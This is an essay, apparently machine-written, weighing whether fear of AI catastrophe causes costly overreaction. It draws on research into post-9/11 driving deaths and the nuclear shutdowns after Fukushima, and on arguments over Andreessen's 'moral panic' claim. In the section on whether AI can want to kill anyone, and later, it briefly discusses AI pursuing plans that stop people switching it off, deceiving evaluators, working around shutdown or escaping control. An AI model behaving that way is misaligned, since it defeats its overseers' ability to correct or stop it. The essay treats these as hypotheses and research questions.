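# Does fear of AI catastrophe cause costly overreaction?

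## Dread risk and its measured costs after September 11 and Fukushima

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. None has happened, and people disagree about whether the fear of one is already doing damage. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other critics call the fear a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the evidence of harm, and expect it to produce harmful policy. Others, including the philosopher Toby Ord, think people and governments usually do too little about very large risks that have never occurred.

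Both camps make claims about costs. An overreaction is a response that costs more than the expected harm it prevents, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. An underreaction is a response so weak that further precautions would prevent more expected harm than they cost. A precaution against a disaster that never comes can still have been worth it, like a smoke alarm in a house that never burns. So critics can't show overreaction just by pointing out that the feared disaster didn't happen. They need cases in which someone has tried to estimate both what the response cost and the expected harm it prevented, and research on the fear of rare disasters supplies a few.

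### Dread and the demand for regulation

In the late 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked Americans to rate hazards such as nuclear power and commercial aviation on whether people ran the risk voluntarily, whether they could control it, how well science understood it, and how many people it might kill at once. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. Slovic and his colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such clusters, to reduce them to two main dimensions. "Dread" covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and "unknown" covers those that seem new or poorly understood.

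The higher a hazard's dread score, the more people wanted its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they wanted from government. The unknown score predicted these preferences much less well. Experts' judgements of risk followed the number of deaths in an average year, but lay people's did not, even though they could estimate those deaths tolerably well when asked. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions, which matters for what happened after Fukushima.

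Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern, with some qualifications. Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, had 382 people rate 24 activities, including newer worries such as global warming and fake news. The two dimensions reappeared in the pooled ratings, but individual people's ratings gave them only modest support, so the dimensions seem to describe hazards better than they describe how any one person judges them. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analyzed American surveys about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and the feeling of dread still clustered together, as did the two ratings of how unknown a hazard was, but lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor for two of the four hazards. All four concern infectious disease, so the split may not carry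 over to technologies. If it does, people could resent having no say over AI without dreading it in Slovic's sense, and a survey that combined the two feelings would be misleading.

### Driving instead of flying

A dread risk is a rare event that could kill many people at once and that people fear more than its average yearly death toll would suggest. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, contrasts such events with preventable medical errors in American hospitals, which by one estimate killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year but led few people to avoid hospitals. Strong fear of a rare event is not a mistake in itself, but it does harm when it pushes people towards something worse. According to Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, emotion that crowds out any thought of probability leads to "harmful overreactions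 to risks".

Gigerenzer's example was the aftermath of September 11, 2001. He hypothesized that Americans flew less after the attacks, that some of them drove instead, and that some of those drivers died on the road. Driving about 12 miles carries the same chance of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles, so replacing a long flight with a drive raises the risk. In December 2001, the psychologist David Myers had already predicted that this shift would cause about 800 additional road deaths in 2002, as Science News reported in *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*.

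The first test, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Gigerenzer, 2004), covered October to December 2001. In those months, 353 more people died on American roads than the average for the same months of 1996 to 2000. That already exceeded the number who died aboard the four hijacked planes, which Gigerenzer later put at 256.

His 2006 paper extended the analysis over a longer period. Airlines' passenger miles fell by 20% in October 2001, 17% in November and 12% in December, compared with a year earlier. No one records how many people decide to drive instead of fly, so he looked for the switch in traffic data. Before the attacks, miles driven in 2001 were 0.9% higher than a year earlier. Growth rose to about 3% for the next twelve months, then dropped to 0.5%. The increase was sharpest on rural interstate highways, where Americans do much of their long-distance driving.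 Growth there went from 1% before the attacks to 5.2% in the last three months of 2001, faded over the following year and then turned slightly negative.

For the third link, Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes after the attacks with a baseline from earlier years. Fatal crashes had been very steady from 1996 to 2000, and the first eight months of 2001 averaged only about nine more a month, so he added nine to the 1996–2000 monthly average. He found 317 fatal crashes above that baseline in the last three months of 2001 and 1,188 in the next nine months, 1,505 in all. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of people who died on the planes. Fatal crashes then returned to the earlier level just as the extra traffic disappeared.

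That coincidence in timing is the study's main strength, but its weakness is that all the evidence comes from national totals. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, the statistician Oliver Kuss objected that nobody can tell from totals why particular people died. The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring individual behaviour from aggregate figures. Americans flew less and more of them died on the road, but without examining the individual deaths, nobody can be sure that the dead would otherwise have flown.

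A second group of critics questioned what the driving figures showed. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) recount in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* that Su, Tran and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so a rise of nearly 3% in late 2001 was to be expected. They found a significant increase in road deaths only in the Northeast, near the attacks, where citations for drink- and drug-driving had also risen. They attributed the increase in deaths to frightened people driving badly under stress, which could have happened without anyone switching from flying to driving.

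Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer responded in 2012 with state-level figures. In the last three months of 2001, driving rose by 27.2 miles per inhabitant per month, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. The increase was only slightly larger in states close to New York, but much larger in states with plenty of highway and many cars per inhabitant. Road deaths rose where driving rose, regardless of distance from New York. This pattern is hard to explain by stress alone. Ayton and colleagues also cite an analysis in which fatal crashes rose more among out-of-state drivers than among local ones, which is consistent with people taking long car trips instead of flying and partly answers Kuss's complaint.

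This doesn't show why people drove instead of flying. New security checks had made flying slower and more unpleasant, and some travellers may have driven to avoid the queues. The attacks probably led to additional deaths on the roads, but 1,595 is a loose estimate, and the number caused by fear is even less certain.

The harm from avoiding a dread risk may depend on what people can switch to. After bombs on four Madrid trains killed 191 people in March 2004, Spaniards avoided trains for about two months, much as Americans had avoided flying after September 11. But López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, found that highway traffic fell and road deaths did not increase. Spain had fewer cars per person than the United States and decades of experience with terrorism, and either might explain the difference.

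Ayton and colleagues compared travel in London after the July 2005 bombings, which killed 52 people, with predictions based on trends in other years. Through the following March, Underground journeys were 7.1% below prediction and counts of cyclists on main roads were 10.6% above it. In the second half of 2005, cyclists suffered 214 more casualties than expected, a rise of 15.4%, while car casualties did not increase. Most of those 214 people were injured rather than killed, so the figure isn't comparable with Gigerenzer's estimate of extra road deaths after September 11. The results do suggest that Londoners, who face a charge for driving into the centre and have little parking there, switched to bicycles out of fear.

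Ayton and colleagues raise a more awkward objection to all these studies, including their own, which is that calling the switch a mistake relies on hindsight. In the autumn of 2001, no traveller knew how many more attacks were coming. A man tried to blow up an airliner in flight fourteen weeks after September 11, and four more bombers tried and failed in London two weeks after the first attack there. If such attempts had repeatedly succeeded, the people who stayed off planes and trains might have looked prudent.

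### When governments act on dread

A government can make everyone pay for its precautions, whereas a nervous traveller mostly endangers himself and his passengers. Ayton and colleagues cite an estimate that the extra American spending on homeland security after September 11 cost between $64 million and $600 million for each life it saved. Regulators normally judge such spending by the value of a statistical life, the amount governments use to value each expected death avoided, which is about $10 million in the United States. By that standard, much of the money bought very little safety, though the calculation depends on how many attacks the measures prevented, which nobody can observe.

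Nuclear power provides a cleaner test because economists can trace the effects of closing reactors through prices, air pollution and death records. In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Public opposition to nuclear power revived, and within 14 months every reactor in the country had stopped. Power companies burned imported coal, gas and oil instead, at an extra cost of about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of national income.

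Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, studied how the resulting rise in electricity prices affected people's health. Each of Japan's ten electricity regions had a single supplier, which needed the government's permission to raise household prices, so prices moved in a few large jumps at different dates. The size of the increases also varied widely by region. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38% in Tokyo, which had drawn 28% of its power from reactors, and by 14% in Okinawa, which had no reactors. Because these differences were driven by regulators and fuel costs rather than household demand, the economists could use them as a natural experiment.

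Neidell and colleagues then tested each step from higher prices to deaths, using monthly data from 21 large cities for 2007 to 2014. Households cut their electricity use a month or two after a price rise, especially in winter, and most Japanese homes heat with electricity. Very cold months had always brought extra deaths, and they brought more where electricity had become more expensive. The researchers estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. Because the cities hold 28% of Japan's population, scaling up gives more than 4,500 deaths nationwide. For comparison, they cite a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually cause 130 deaths in total.

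To judge whether the shutdown was an overreaction, one has to compare the harm it caused with the harm from accidents it might have prevented. The 130 deaths came from an accident that had already happened, so they are the wrong comparison. The right one still strongly supports the critics. If another meltdown would also have caused about 130 radiation deaths, the shutdown would have had to prevent about 35 meltdowns in four years to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Including the harm from evacuations and the loss of contaminated land would lower that number, but not to a plausible level. The national figure is also somewhat uncertain, because it assumes that people in small towns responded to prices as people in big cities did.

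Germany responded to the Fukushima accident by closing more than half of its nuclear capacity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) first put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution from fossil-fuel plants. Press coverage settled on 1,100 additional deaths a year, which the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported along with a 12% rise in local air pollution. That figure still circulates, but in the published version of the paper (2022), Jarvis and colleagues lower their cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

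Germany was building wind and solar power while it closed its reactors, which makes it hard to know what would have happened without the closures. Jarvis and colleagues applied machine learning to hourly records of each power plant's output to estimate how the system would have run with the reactors still open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. *Out of phase*, a summary from their research group, emLab, adds that this remains true after allowing for the faster growth of renewables, and that the effects lasted through 2019.

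Unlike the Japanese study, this one compares costs with benefits, as the definition of overreaction requires. The economists found that even the largest estimates of the benefit from fewer accidents and less nuclear waste fell far short of the closures' cost of $12 billion a year. When they lowered their cost estimate, they still concluded that policymakers could justify the phase-out only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of an accident. Of the cases measured so far, this is probably the best example of a government overreacting to a dread risk. According to emLab, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. People notice a meltdown on the news more readily than deaths from coal smoke, because nobody can identify the particular people the smoke killed.

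### A defence of dread

Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, dispute the assumption made so far that all deaths count equally, and that it is a bias to fear a hundred deaths at once more than a hundred spread over ten years. They argue that a mass loss also removes the children the victims would have had, and removes them sooner.

Their simplest example has 40 people in four age groups of ten. At each step every young adult has one child, everyone moves up a group, and the oldest die. If a disaster kills five young adults at once, the population drops to 35, then to 30 because five children are never born, and it stays there. If a disease instead kills one young adult at each of five steps, the population falls to the same 30 but doesn't reach it until the sixth step. Five people die in each case, but the population loses 20 more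 years of life in total to the disaster than to the disease.

Bodemer and colleagues then ran fuller simulations, first with 160 people, roughly the size of a prehistoric band, and then with the population of the United States. The sudden loss was worse in nearly every case. The gap was widest when the victims were children or young adults. In the small population, it shrank and sometimes reversed when the victims were old. They acknowledge that other assumptions could favour the opposite result.

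Their model makes a valid point, but a narrower one than their conclusion that fear of dread risks should not count as an irrational bias. In the 40-person example, both populations end up the same size, so the whole difference comes from the deaths arriving earlier. In the American version, a single disaster kills a fifth of an age group, which for children would mean well over ten million people. September 11 killed about 3,000. The effect of that loss on the country's later population is negligible and gives no one a reason to drive instead of fly. Dread also doesn't seem to track the population loss in the model. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, found in experiments that the typical person's fear reached its maximum at about 100 deaths, whereas the population loss keeps growing as deaths increase.

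The defence is much stronger for an AI catastrophe, which by definition would be closer to the simulated disasters than to any terrorist attack. Even the simulations don't capture extinction, though, because in all of them a population survives and goes on having children.

### Four conditions for measuring an overreaction

The road-death and nuclear studies could measure the harm caused by fear because four conditions held, at least roughly. The feared risk had a known frequency, fear changed what people or governments did, the substitute caused measurable harm, and the error showed up in data. Fear of AI catastrophe clearly meets the second condition. Legislators have drafted bills and AI companies have written safety policies with catastrophe in mind, though how much these have changed in practice is a separate question.

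The AI case meets the condition about substitutes only in part. When Americans stopped flying they drove instead, and when Germany closed reactors it burned coal. Driving and burning coal kill people at rates that researchers know well. The alternative to building AI quickly is to build it more slowly or leave someone else to build it. That could do great harm, for instance by delaying a medical treatment that would have saved many lives. But this harm consists of lost or delayed benefits, so estimating it requires guessing what the faster technology would have delivered.

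AI catastrophe has no past record from which to estimate its frequency, whereas airlines have decades of flights. Nuclear accident risk is harder to estimate than airline risk because there have been very few meltdowns, but Jarvis and colleagues found the phase-out too expensive even using the largest estimates of that risk. No record sets a comparable upper limit for AI catastrophe, and people who accept the same facts about present systems give probabilities that differ enormously. Travellers in autumn 2001 faced a mild version of this problem, which cleared up within months as no further attacks came.

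Mistakes in AI policy also may not show up in data. If a government slows AI down and no catastrophe follows, the outcome looks the same whether the precaution worked or the danger never existed. By contrast, American road deaths rose for a year after September 11 and then fell back, so the increase could be counted. If a government does too little about AI, the evidence of its mistake could be very clear, but only once a catastrophe had happened.

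## Arguments from past panics and from unprecedented risks

Since no AI catastrophe has happened, people who think the fear is excessive mostly argue from past fears of new technologies, many of which look silly now. People who take the danger seriously also argue from history, but they point to disasters that caught everyone unprepared. Each side is choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new case is.

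### Andreessen's argument

The best-known sceptical argument comes from Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*. Without its insults, it runs roughly like this:

1. Every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, sets off a moral panic.
2. The present alarm about AI is another moral panic.
3. Two kinds of people use the panic to demand regulation. "Baptists" sincerely believe that rules will prevent a disaster, while "bootleggers" expect to make money from the rules.
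4. The bootleggers usually win, so the rules protect big companies from competition and everyone else loses.

The labels come from American bans on alcohol, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and smugglers profited from.

Andreessen concedes that many technologies have had bad effects and that a panic can start from a legitimate concern. He doesn't say that past panics prove AI safe. His case for dismissing the fear of extinction altogether also depends on a separate argument that AI cannot want to kill anyone.

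### What a list of false alarms can prove

Andreessen bases his history of panics on Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper warnings about new inventions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun cited the same site, along with the examples of the printing press and the railway, in a public debate in June 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) also uses history as a guide and concludes that technology makes lives better.

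The writer Alan Jacobs, in marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, why those people aren't in the archive. A collection of warnings that now look foolish doesn't show how often warnings come true. It also leaves out technologies that people gave up because the warnings were right, such as passenger airships, whose critics are rarely remembered as pessimists.

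The blogger Scott Alexander made the same complaint in a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He describes a "coffeepocalypse" argument, in which people reason that because past fears about coffee proved wrong, AI will turn out fine too. He replies that one false alarm proves only that false alarms happen, which everyone already knew. If the example is meant to stand for many others, someone has to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander thinks nobody has. He lists tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin as dangers that people underestimated. He also admits that his own side argues this way. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but that story doesn't show that superintelligence, meaning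 AI far more capable than any human, is possible.

The share of serious warnings that came true would settle the matter. Andreessen's examples are all warnings that did not come true. Several of Alexander's are cases where too few people worried, which bear on whether people neglect danger but not on how reliable their warnings are. Neither man attempts a proper count, which would require choosing a set of warnings before knowing how they turned out.

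Even a careful count would include cases that both sides could claim. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2026), in *Fear Is Not an Argument*, brings up the Year-2000 bug. People feared that software storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Little went wrong, but programmers had spent years repairing the software, and it is hard to say how much would have broken if they hadn't.

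Skeptics also compare fear of AI catastrophe to prophecies of the end of the world. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer writes that people have always believed a rupture was coming, and that every generation of believers has thought itself the exception. Andreessen likewise compares the AI safety movement to an apocalyptic cult. These prophecies have failed every time, but if one had come true, nobody would be alive to record it, so the record of failure is weaker evidence than it looks. It still gives some reason to distrust people who feel certain that the end is near, but it is little help in judging an argument based on how particular machines behave.

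Researchers worried about AI often prefer a third comparison, to what happened to other large animals when humans spread across the world. This gives a much higher rate of disaster. It also depends on the assumption that AI will resemble a competing species, which is much of what people disagree about.

### Does the alarm fit the definition of a moral panic?

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), his study of the British outcry over seaside fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later drew up five criteria, which Cohen adopted in a new introduction to his book. A moral panic must involve widespread concern, hostility towards a culprit, broad agreement that the threat is real, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and volatility, meaning that the alarm flares up suddenly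 and then dies down.

AI clearly meets the first criterion. It partly meets the second, since many people are hostile to AI companies. But these companies are unlike Cohen's folk devils, who were teenagers with little power to answer back, because they are rich and employ some of the people raising the alarm. Agreement is patchy, as the quarrels among commentators in autumn 2026 show. The alarm also hasn't been volatile so far. Andreessen described a full-blown panic in June 2023, and more than three years later it hadn't gone away.

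That leaves disproportion, which matters most. Newspaper readers could compare reports of seaside riots with the modest damage the mods and rockers had done, but no one can yet compare fears of a future catastrophe with the damage it does. A critic who calls the fear of AI disproportionate must already have decided that the danger is small, so the label isn't evidence that it is.

Andreessen also traces the fear to old stories such as Prometheus and *Frankenstein*. These stories may well explain why people picture the danger as a creature turning on its maker, and why that picture spreads so easily. But a danger that people picture through myths can still be real, whether or not it would arise the way they imagine.

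### Baptists, bootleggers and bad rules

Andreessen's example of bootleggers winning is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the big banks captured the law and are now much larger. Fortune (2023) found this account broadly fair, since the same few banks still dominate Wall Street and many experts think the law was ineffectual. It also pointed out that the next banking crisis, in 2023, began in regional banks rather than the big ones. One law is weak evidence that bootleggers usually win, and we can't tell from the big banks' growth how large or fragile they would have become without the law.

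The point about bootleggers still has some force, because companies do lobby for rules that hurt their competitors, and a frightened public may not look closely at who drafted them. But this could happen whether or not AI is dangerous. Andreessen says bootleggers exploit the Baptists even when the Baptists are right. If so, his argument is a reason to keep AI companies from writing their own rules, but it gives no reason to think the danger is imaginary.

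People on every side of the debate can also be accused of self-interest. Andreessen suggests that people who draw a salary for studying AI risk are bootleggers too, but he invests in AI companies and would lose money from strict regulation. An essay in New Humanist makes the same observation about Peter Thiel, an investor in OpenAI and the data company Palantir, who warned early on that fear-driven overregulation could do more harm than good. The essay still treats his warning as worth considering, which seems right, because whether AI rules do more harm than good depends on what they require and prevent.

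Andreessen's remaining worry is about delay. In the closing section of his essay, which his firm a16z published, he calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all and urges the West to build as fast as it can. This at least identifies a harm from caution that could be very large, but he assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it.

### Whether AI can want to kill anyone

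Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that AI is mathematics and code, which people own and control. In his view, it did not evolve a drive to survive, as animals did, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

People who fear AI generally argue that it can have goals without being alive, in the sense that a chess program has no feelings about winning but reliably finds moves that win. A far more capable system searching for ways to reach some outcome could settle on plans in which people can't switch it off, because those plans succeed more often. Jacobs finds Andreessen inconsistent on this point, because Andreessen promises earlier in his essay that every child will have an AI tutor of infinite patience and compassion. Andreessen could reply that he means compassionate behaviour with no feeling behind it, but then AI could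 also behave dangerously without feeling anything.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered a week later in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023). He wrote that it is "obviously false" that people completely control whatever they build, and that a programmer like Andreessen should know it. He gave the example of Chernobyl, whose engineers didn't want a meltdown. Patel is surely right that people can lose control of a machine they own. But his example doesn't show that losing control could lead to extinction, because the damage from Chernobyl was limited and people eventually contained it.

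Andreessen also objects that nobody can test the claim that AI will kill everyone. Lemire agrees, calling the claim vague and unfalsifiable, though he allows that it might be true. The objection is fair to the claim as a whole, but researchers can test parts of it, such as whether AI systems deceive the people evaluating them or work around attempts to shut them down. Forecasts of how quickly AI will improve are also testable, and the sceptics have made some of these themselves.

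### What Gigerenzer says about AI

Gerd Gigerenzer's research on driving after September 11 gives critics their best example of harmful fear. In *From the Page* (2025), an extract from his book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), he rejects both what he calls "technophobic panic" and the hype about AI. He recalls that doctors once warned that train passengers would suffocate, and that when radio spread, people worried that children needed rest instead of jazz.

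His reasons concern the limits of algorithms. In *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about the book, he sets out a "stable world principle". Algorithms beat people at well-defined tasks that don't change unexpectedly, such as chess or routine industrial work. They do badly when the future differs from the past, especially where human behaviour matters, as in forecasting flu or judging whether a defendant will reoffend. He describes a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, as an elaborate form of regression, the statistical technique of fitting a curve to data. He says it will therefore never turn itself into a superintelligence, just as a car with a million horsepower is still a car.

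He does worry about surveillance. He compares the internet to a coffeehouse that gives away coffee and drives its rivals out of business, then records every conversation and sends salespeople to interrupt the customers. In a later interview, LMU's *The walls of the foyer were a riot of colors* (2025), he says that people often tell stories about an all-powerful superintelligence to attract attention, spread fear and distract from real problems. He sees the real danger in the billionaires who control AI. According to the notes to El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, he thinks the deeper risk is that people become duller and less independent, and that an AI takeover is a distraction.

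Gigerenzer does not appear to have applied his dread-risk findings to AI catastrophe. Others draw that link, and the same psychology can lead them to conclude that people react too little rather than too much. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, the investment writer Joe Wiggins (2026) imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most people would refuse it. Yet Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and the public hardly reacts. Wiggins explains this by the affect heuristic, people's habit of judging a risk by the emotion it stirs up, and argues that AI stirs up too little.

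A result from October 2026 counts against Gigerenzer's forecast. An AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. It held that the time any method needs must, in the worst cases, grow exponentially with *n*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (Anthropic, October 2026) presented the company's own method for beating the exponential limit, the core of which one of its internal models found with no human input.

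Gigerenzer could fairly answer that mathematics is about as stable a world as exists, since a proof doesn't stop being valid when people change their habits. So the result barely affects his doubts about predicting human behaviour. It weakens his argument from regression much more. If a neural network can settle a question that specialists couldn't, calling it a statistical technique doesn't obviously limit what it can do. That removes one reason for thinking AI catastrophe impossible, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, since a machine could be brilliant at proofs and still do what people ask. The result also doesn't affect his findings about September 11, which never depended on his views about computers.

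### Why people might neglect unprecedented risks

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues that societies systematically mishandle very rare catastrophes for three main reasons. First, people judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no memory of an event that has never occurred. Second, they become numb as the number of victims rises, so a million deaths may move them less than one. Third, the threat of being sued or voted out normally makes companies and politicians careful, but it deters them less when a disaster could leave no court or electorate to punish them.

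Wiener's account fits well with the research on costly fear. Americans avoided planes after watching the attacks on television, and Germany closed reactors after a meltdown seen around the world. Fear ran high because people had a fresh example. Wiener's reasoning implies that before a disaster, when people have no such example, experts will be more worried than the public. Hubinger's estimate and the indifference that puzzles Wiggins match that pattern. AI fits it less neatly than an asteroid strike does, though, because films have supplied vivid images of killer robots without any real event. Those images may also lead people to dismiss the whole subject as fiction.

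If Wiener is right, neglect could quickly turn into overreaction. An AI accident that killed a few hundred people would give people a memorable example, and governments might then pass costly rules aimed at that kind of accident while still ignoring worse ones.

Alexander's objection to the coffee argument applies here too, because people can name a bias towards complacency as easily as a bias towards panic. Wiener's reasons explain how people could neglect a serious danger from AI, but they would equally explain why people ignored a danger that didn't exist. He also warns that precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely, so he would not endorse every proposed safety measure.

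In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argue against judging risks by past deaths. A long record is a good guide to quantities like height, because even the tallest person alive barely changes the average of a thousand people. It is a less reliable guide to quantities like wealth, because one billionaire can have more than the other 999 people combined. Deaths from falls behave like height, but deaths from war and epidemics behave like wealth, since one event can exceed everything in the record before it. By this reasoning, a low death toll from AI so far would be poor evidence of safety.

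They add an argument about ruin, meaning harm that is total and irreversible. If an activity carries a probability *p* of ruin each year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If *p* is one in a thousand, ruin is about 63% likely within a thousand years. No benefits can make up for ruin, because nothing comes after it. They therefore want anyone who proposes an activity that could cause global ruin to prove it safe. They would judge local dangers, including nuclear power on a small enough scale, by ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Someone could therefore accept their principle and still think Germany's closures were a mistake.

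It is hard to decide which risks belong on the list. Taleb and his co-authors included genetically modified crops, which farmers have kept planting widely for more than a decade since without a global disaster. By the paper's own logic, a decade without disaster proves little, so it is hard to say what evidence would ever justify relaxing precautions. AI belongs on the list more clearly than crops do, because researchers who build it describe ways it could escape control everywhere at once. But slowing it down may also carry some risk of ruin, for instance if a less careful developer takes the lead. When both choices carry a chance of ruin, the principle no longer clearly favors either one, and people have to go back to estimating probabilities.

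### The argument in autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, few sceptics based their case on AI being weak. Andreessen had shifted his emphasis by April. In a podcast interview, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argued that utopians and doomers both expect change too soon, because a world of eight billion people is messy and slow to adapt. This claim is more modest than his earlier one about toasters, and easier to defend. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) usefully distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, since someone can want AI companies to test their products thoroughly without expecting human extinction.

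The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) takes the other side in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, arguing from experts' track records. He says that one group of experts has been wrong about AI for over a decade while saying reasonable things, and that another group has been right while saying things that sound insane. He used to side with the first group, and in 2024 he laughed when ChatGPT couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". He now thinks events are running five months ahead of the second group's scariest predictions.

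Track records are better evidence than anecdotes about coffee, and this one counts against anybody who said that AI had stopped improving. But Bregman picked his two groups after seeing the results, which is much the same fault that Alexander finds in lists of false alarms. His losing side consists of people who called AI a con or a bubble, and leaves out those who expected rapid progress but still thought people would stay in control. The winning side was right about how fast AI would improve, but no forecaster has a track record yet on whether AI will kill large numbers of people.

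The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, contends that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Companies do gain something when people believe their product is powerful enough to end the world. But on 24 November 2026, in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release", Axios reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. This fits poorly with Ball's view, because telling customers that the best product can't go on sale would be a strange way to market it. The employees know these models better than outside critics do, but they also spend their days among people who share their worries, and Axios was reporting their fears rather than measuring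 the danger.

Bregman ends by asking people to call their representatives, protest and donate to safety organizations. Kevin Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, finds this ludicrous, because nobody who truly expected armageddon would respond by asking a senator for regulations. Andreessen had made a similar criticism of AI developers who warn of doom and keep building. A person can believe in a danger and have no better option than a phone call, so the mismatch doesn't show that the belief is insincere. It does count against the idea that fear of AI has already driven ordinary people to costly overreaction. Bregman asks his readers for a little time and money, whereas the Americans who avoided flying in 2001 changed how they travelled within weeks, and some died as a result.

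## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to large risks

Nobody can observe how people respond to an AI catastrophe, so psychologists study how people respond to descriptions of large risks. Critics of the fear can point to probability neglect, the tendency to react to how vivid a bad outcome is while ignoring how likely it is. People who think the danger gets too little attention point to scope insensitivity, the tendency to value preventing a large harm hardly more than preventing a much smaller one of the same kind. The best-known experiments on these biases involved electric shocks and drowning birds rather than AI.

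### Probability neglect

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked some people to imagine an experiment that might give them a painful but harmless electric shock, and others to imagine one that might cost them $20. They told some people in each group that the chance was 1% and others that it was 99%, then asked how much they would pay to avoid the shock or the loss. The median payment to avoid losing the $20 rose from $1 at 1% to $18 at 99%, but the median payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

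The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this result to explain bad regulation. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that people feeling strong emotion think about the outcome and not its likelihood, and then demand laws against dangers that will almost certainly never materialise. He expects the bias to weaken when people can see what they give up for a precaution. Frequent flyers, for example, are less willing to spend money and wait in queues to make an air disaster slightly less likely. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), he applies the idea to unlikely catastrophes in general, and critics make a similar argument about AI.

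The evidence for the bias is decent but not overwhelming. Makani and colleagues (2024) list several later studies in which people made worse decisions when the outcomes stirred emotion. In one, Swiss students said what they would pay to avoid side effects such as memory loss, and the researchers used each student's answers to match the side effects with sums of money. That makes it harder to argue that the emotional outcomes were simply worse. However, FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat Rottenstreich and Hsee's work. The attempt failed, with a tiny effect in the opposite direction, but it tested their claim about attractive outcomes, not the one about an electric shock.

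Even if the bias is as strong as Sunstein thinks, it doesn't clearly support the critics. Someone who ignores probability will do too much about unlikely harms and too little about likely ones, so the bias implies overreaction only if AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Sunstein says that people who neglect probability may treat some real risks as if they didn't exist. He also allows, in a footnote, that people might do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability. Many people would put AI catastrophe in that category.

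### Scope insensitivity

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group heard that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

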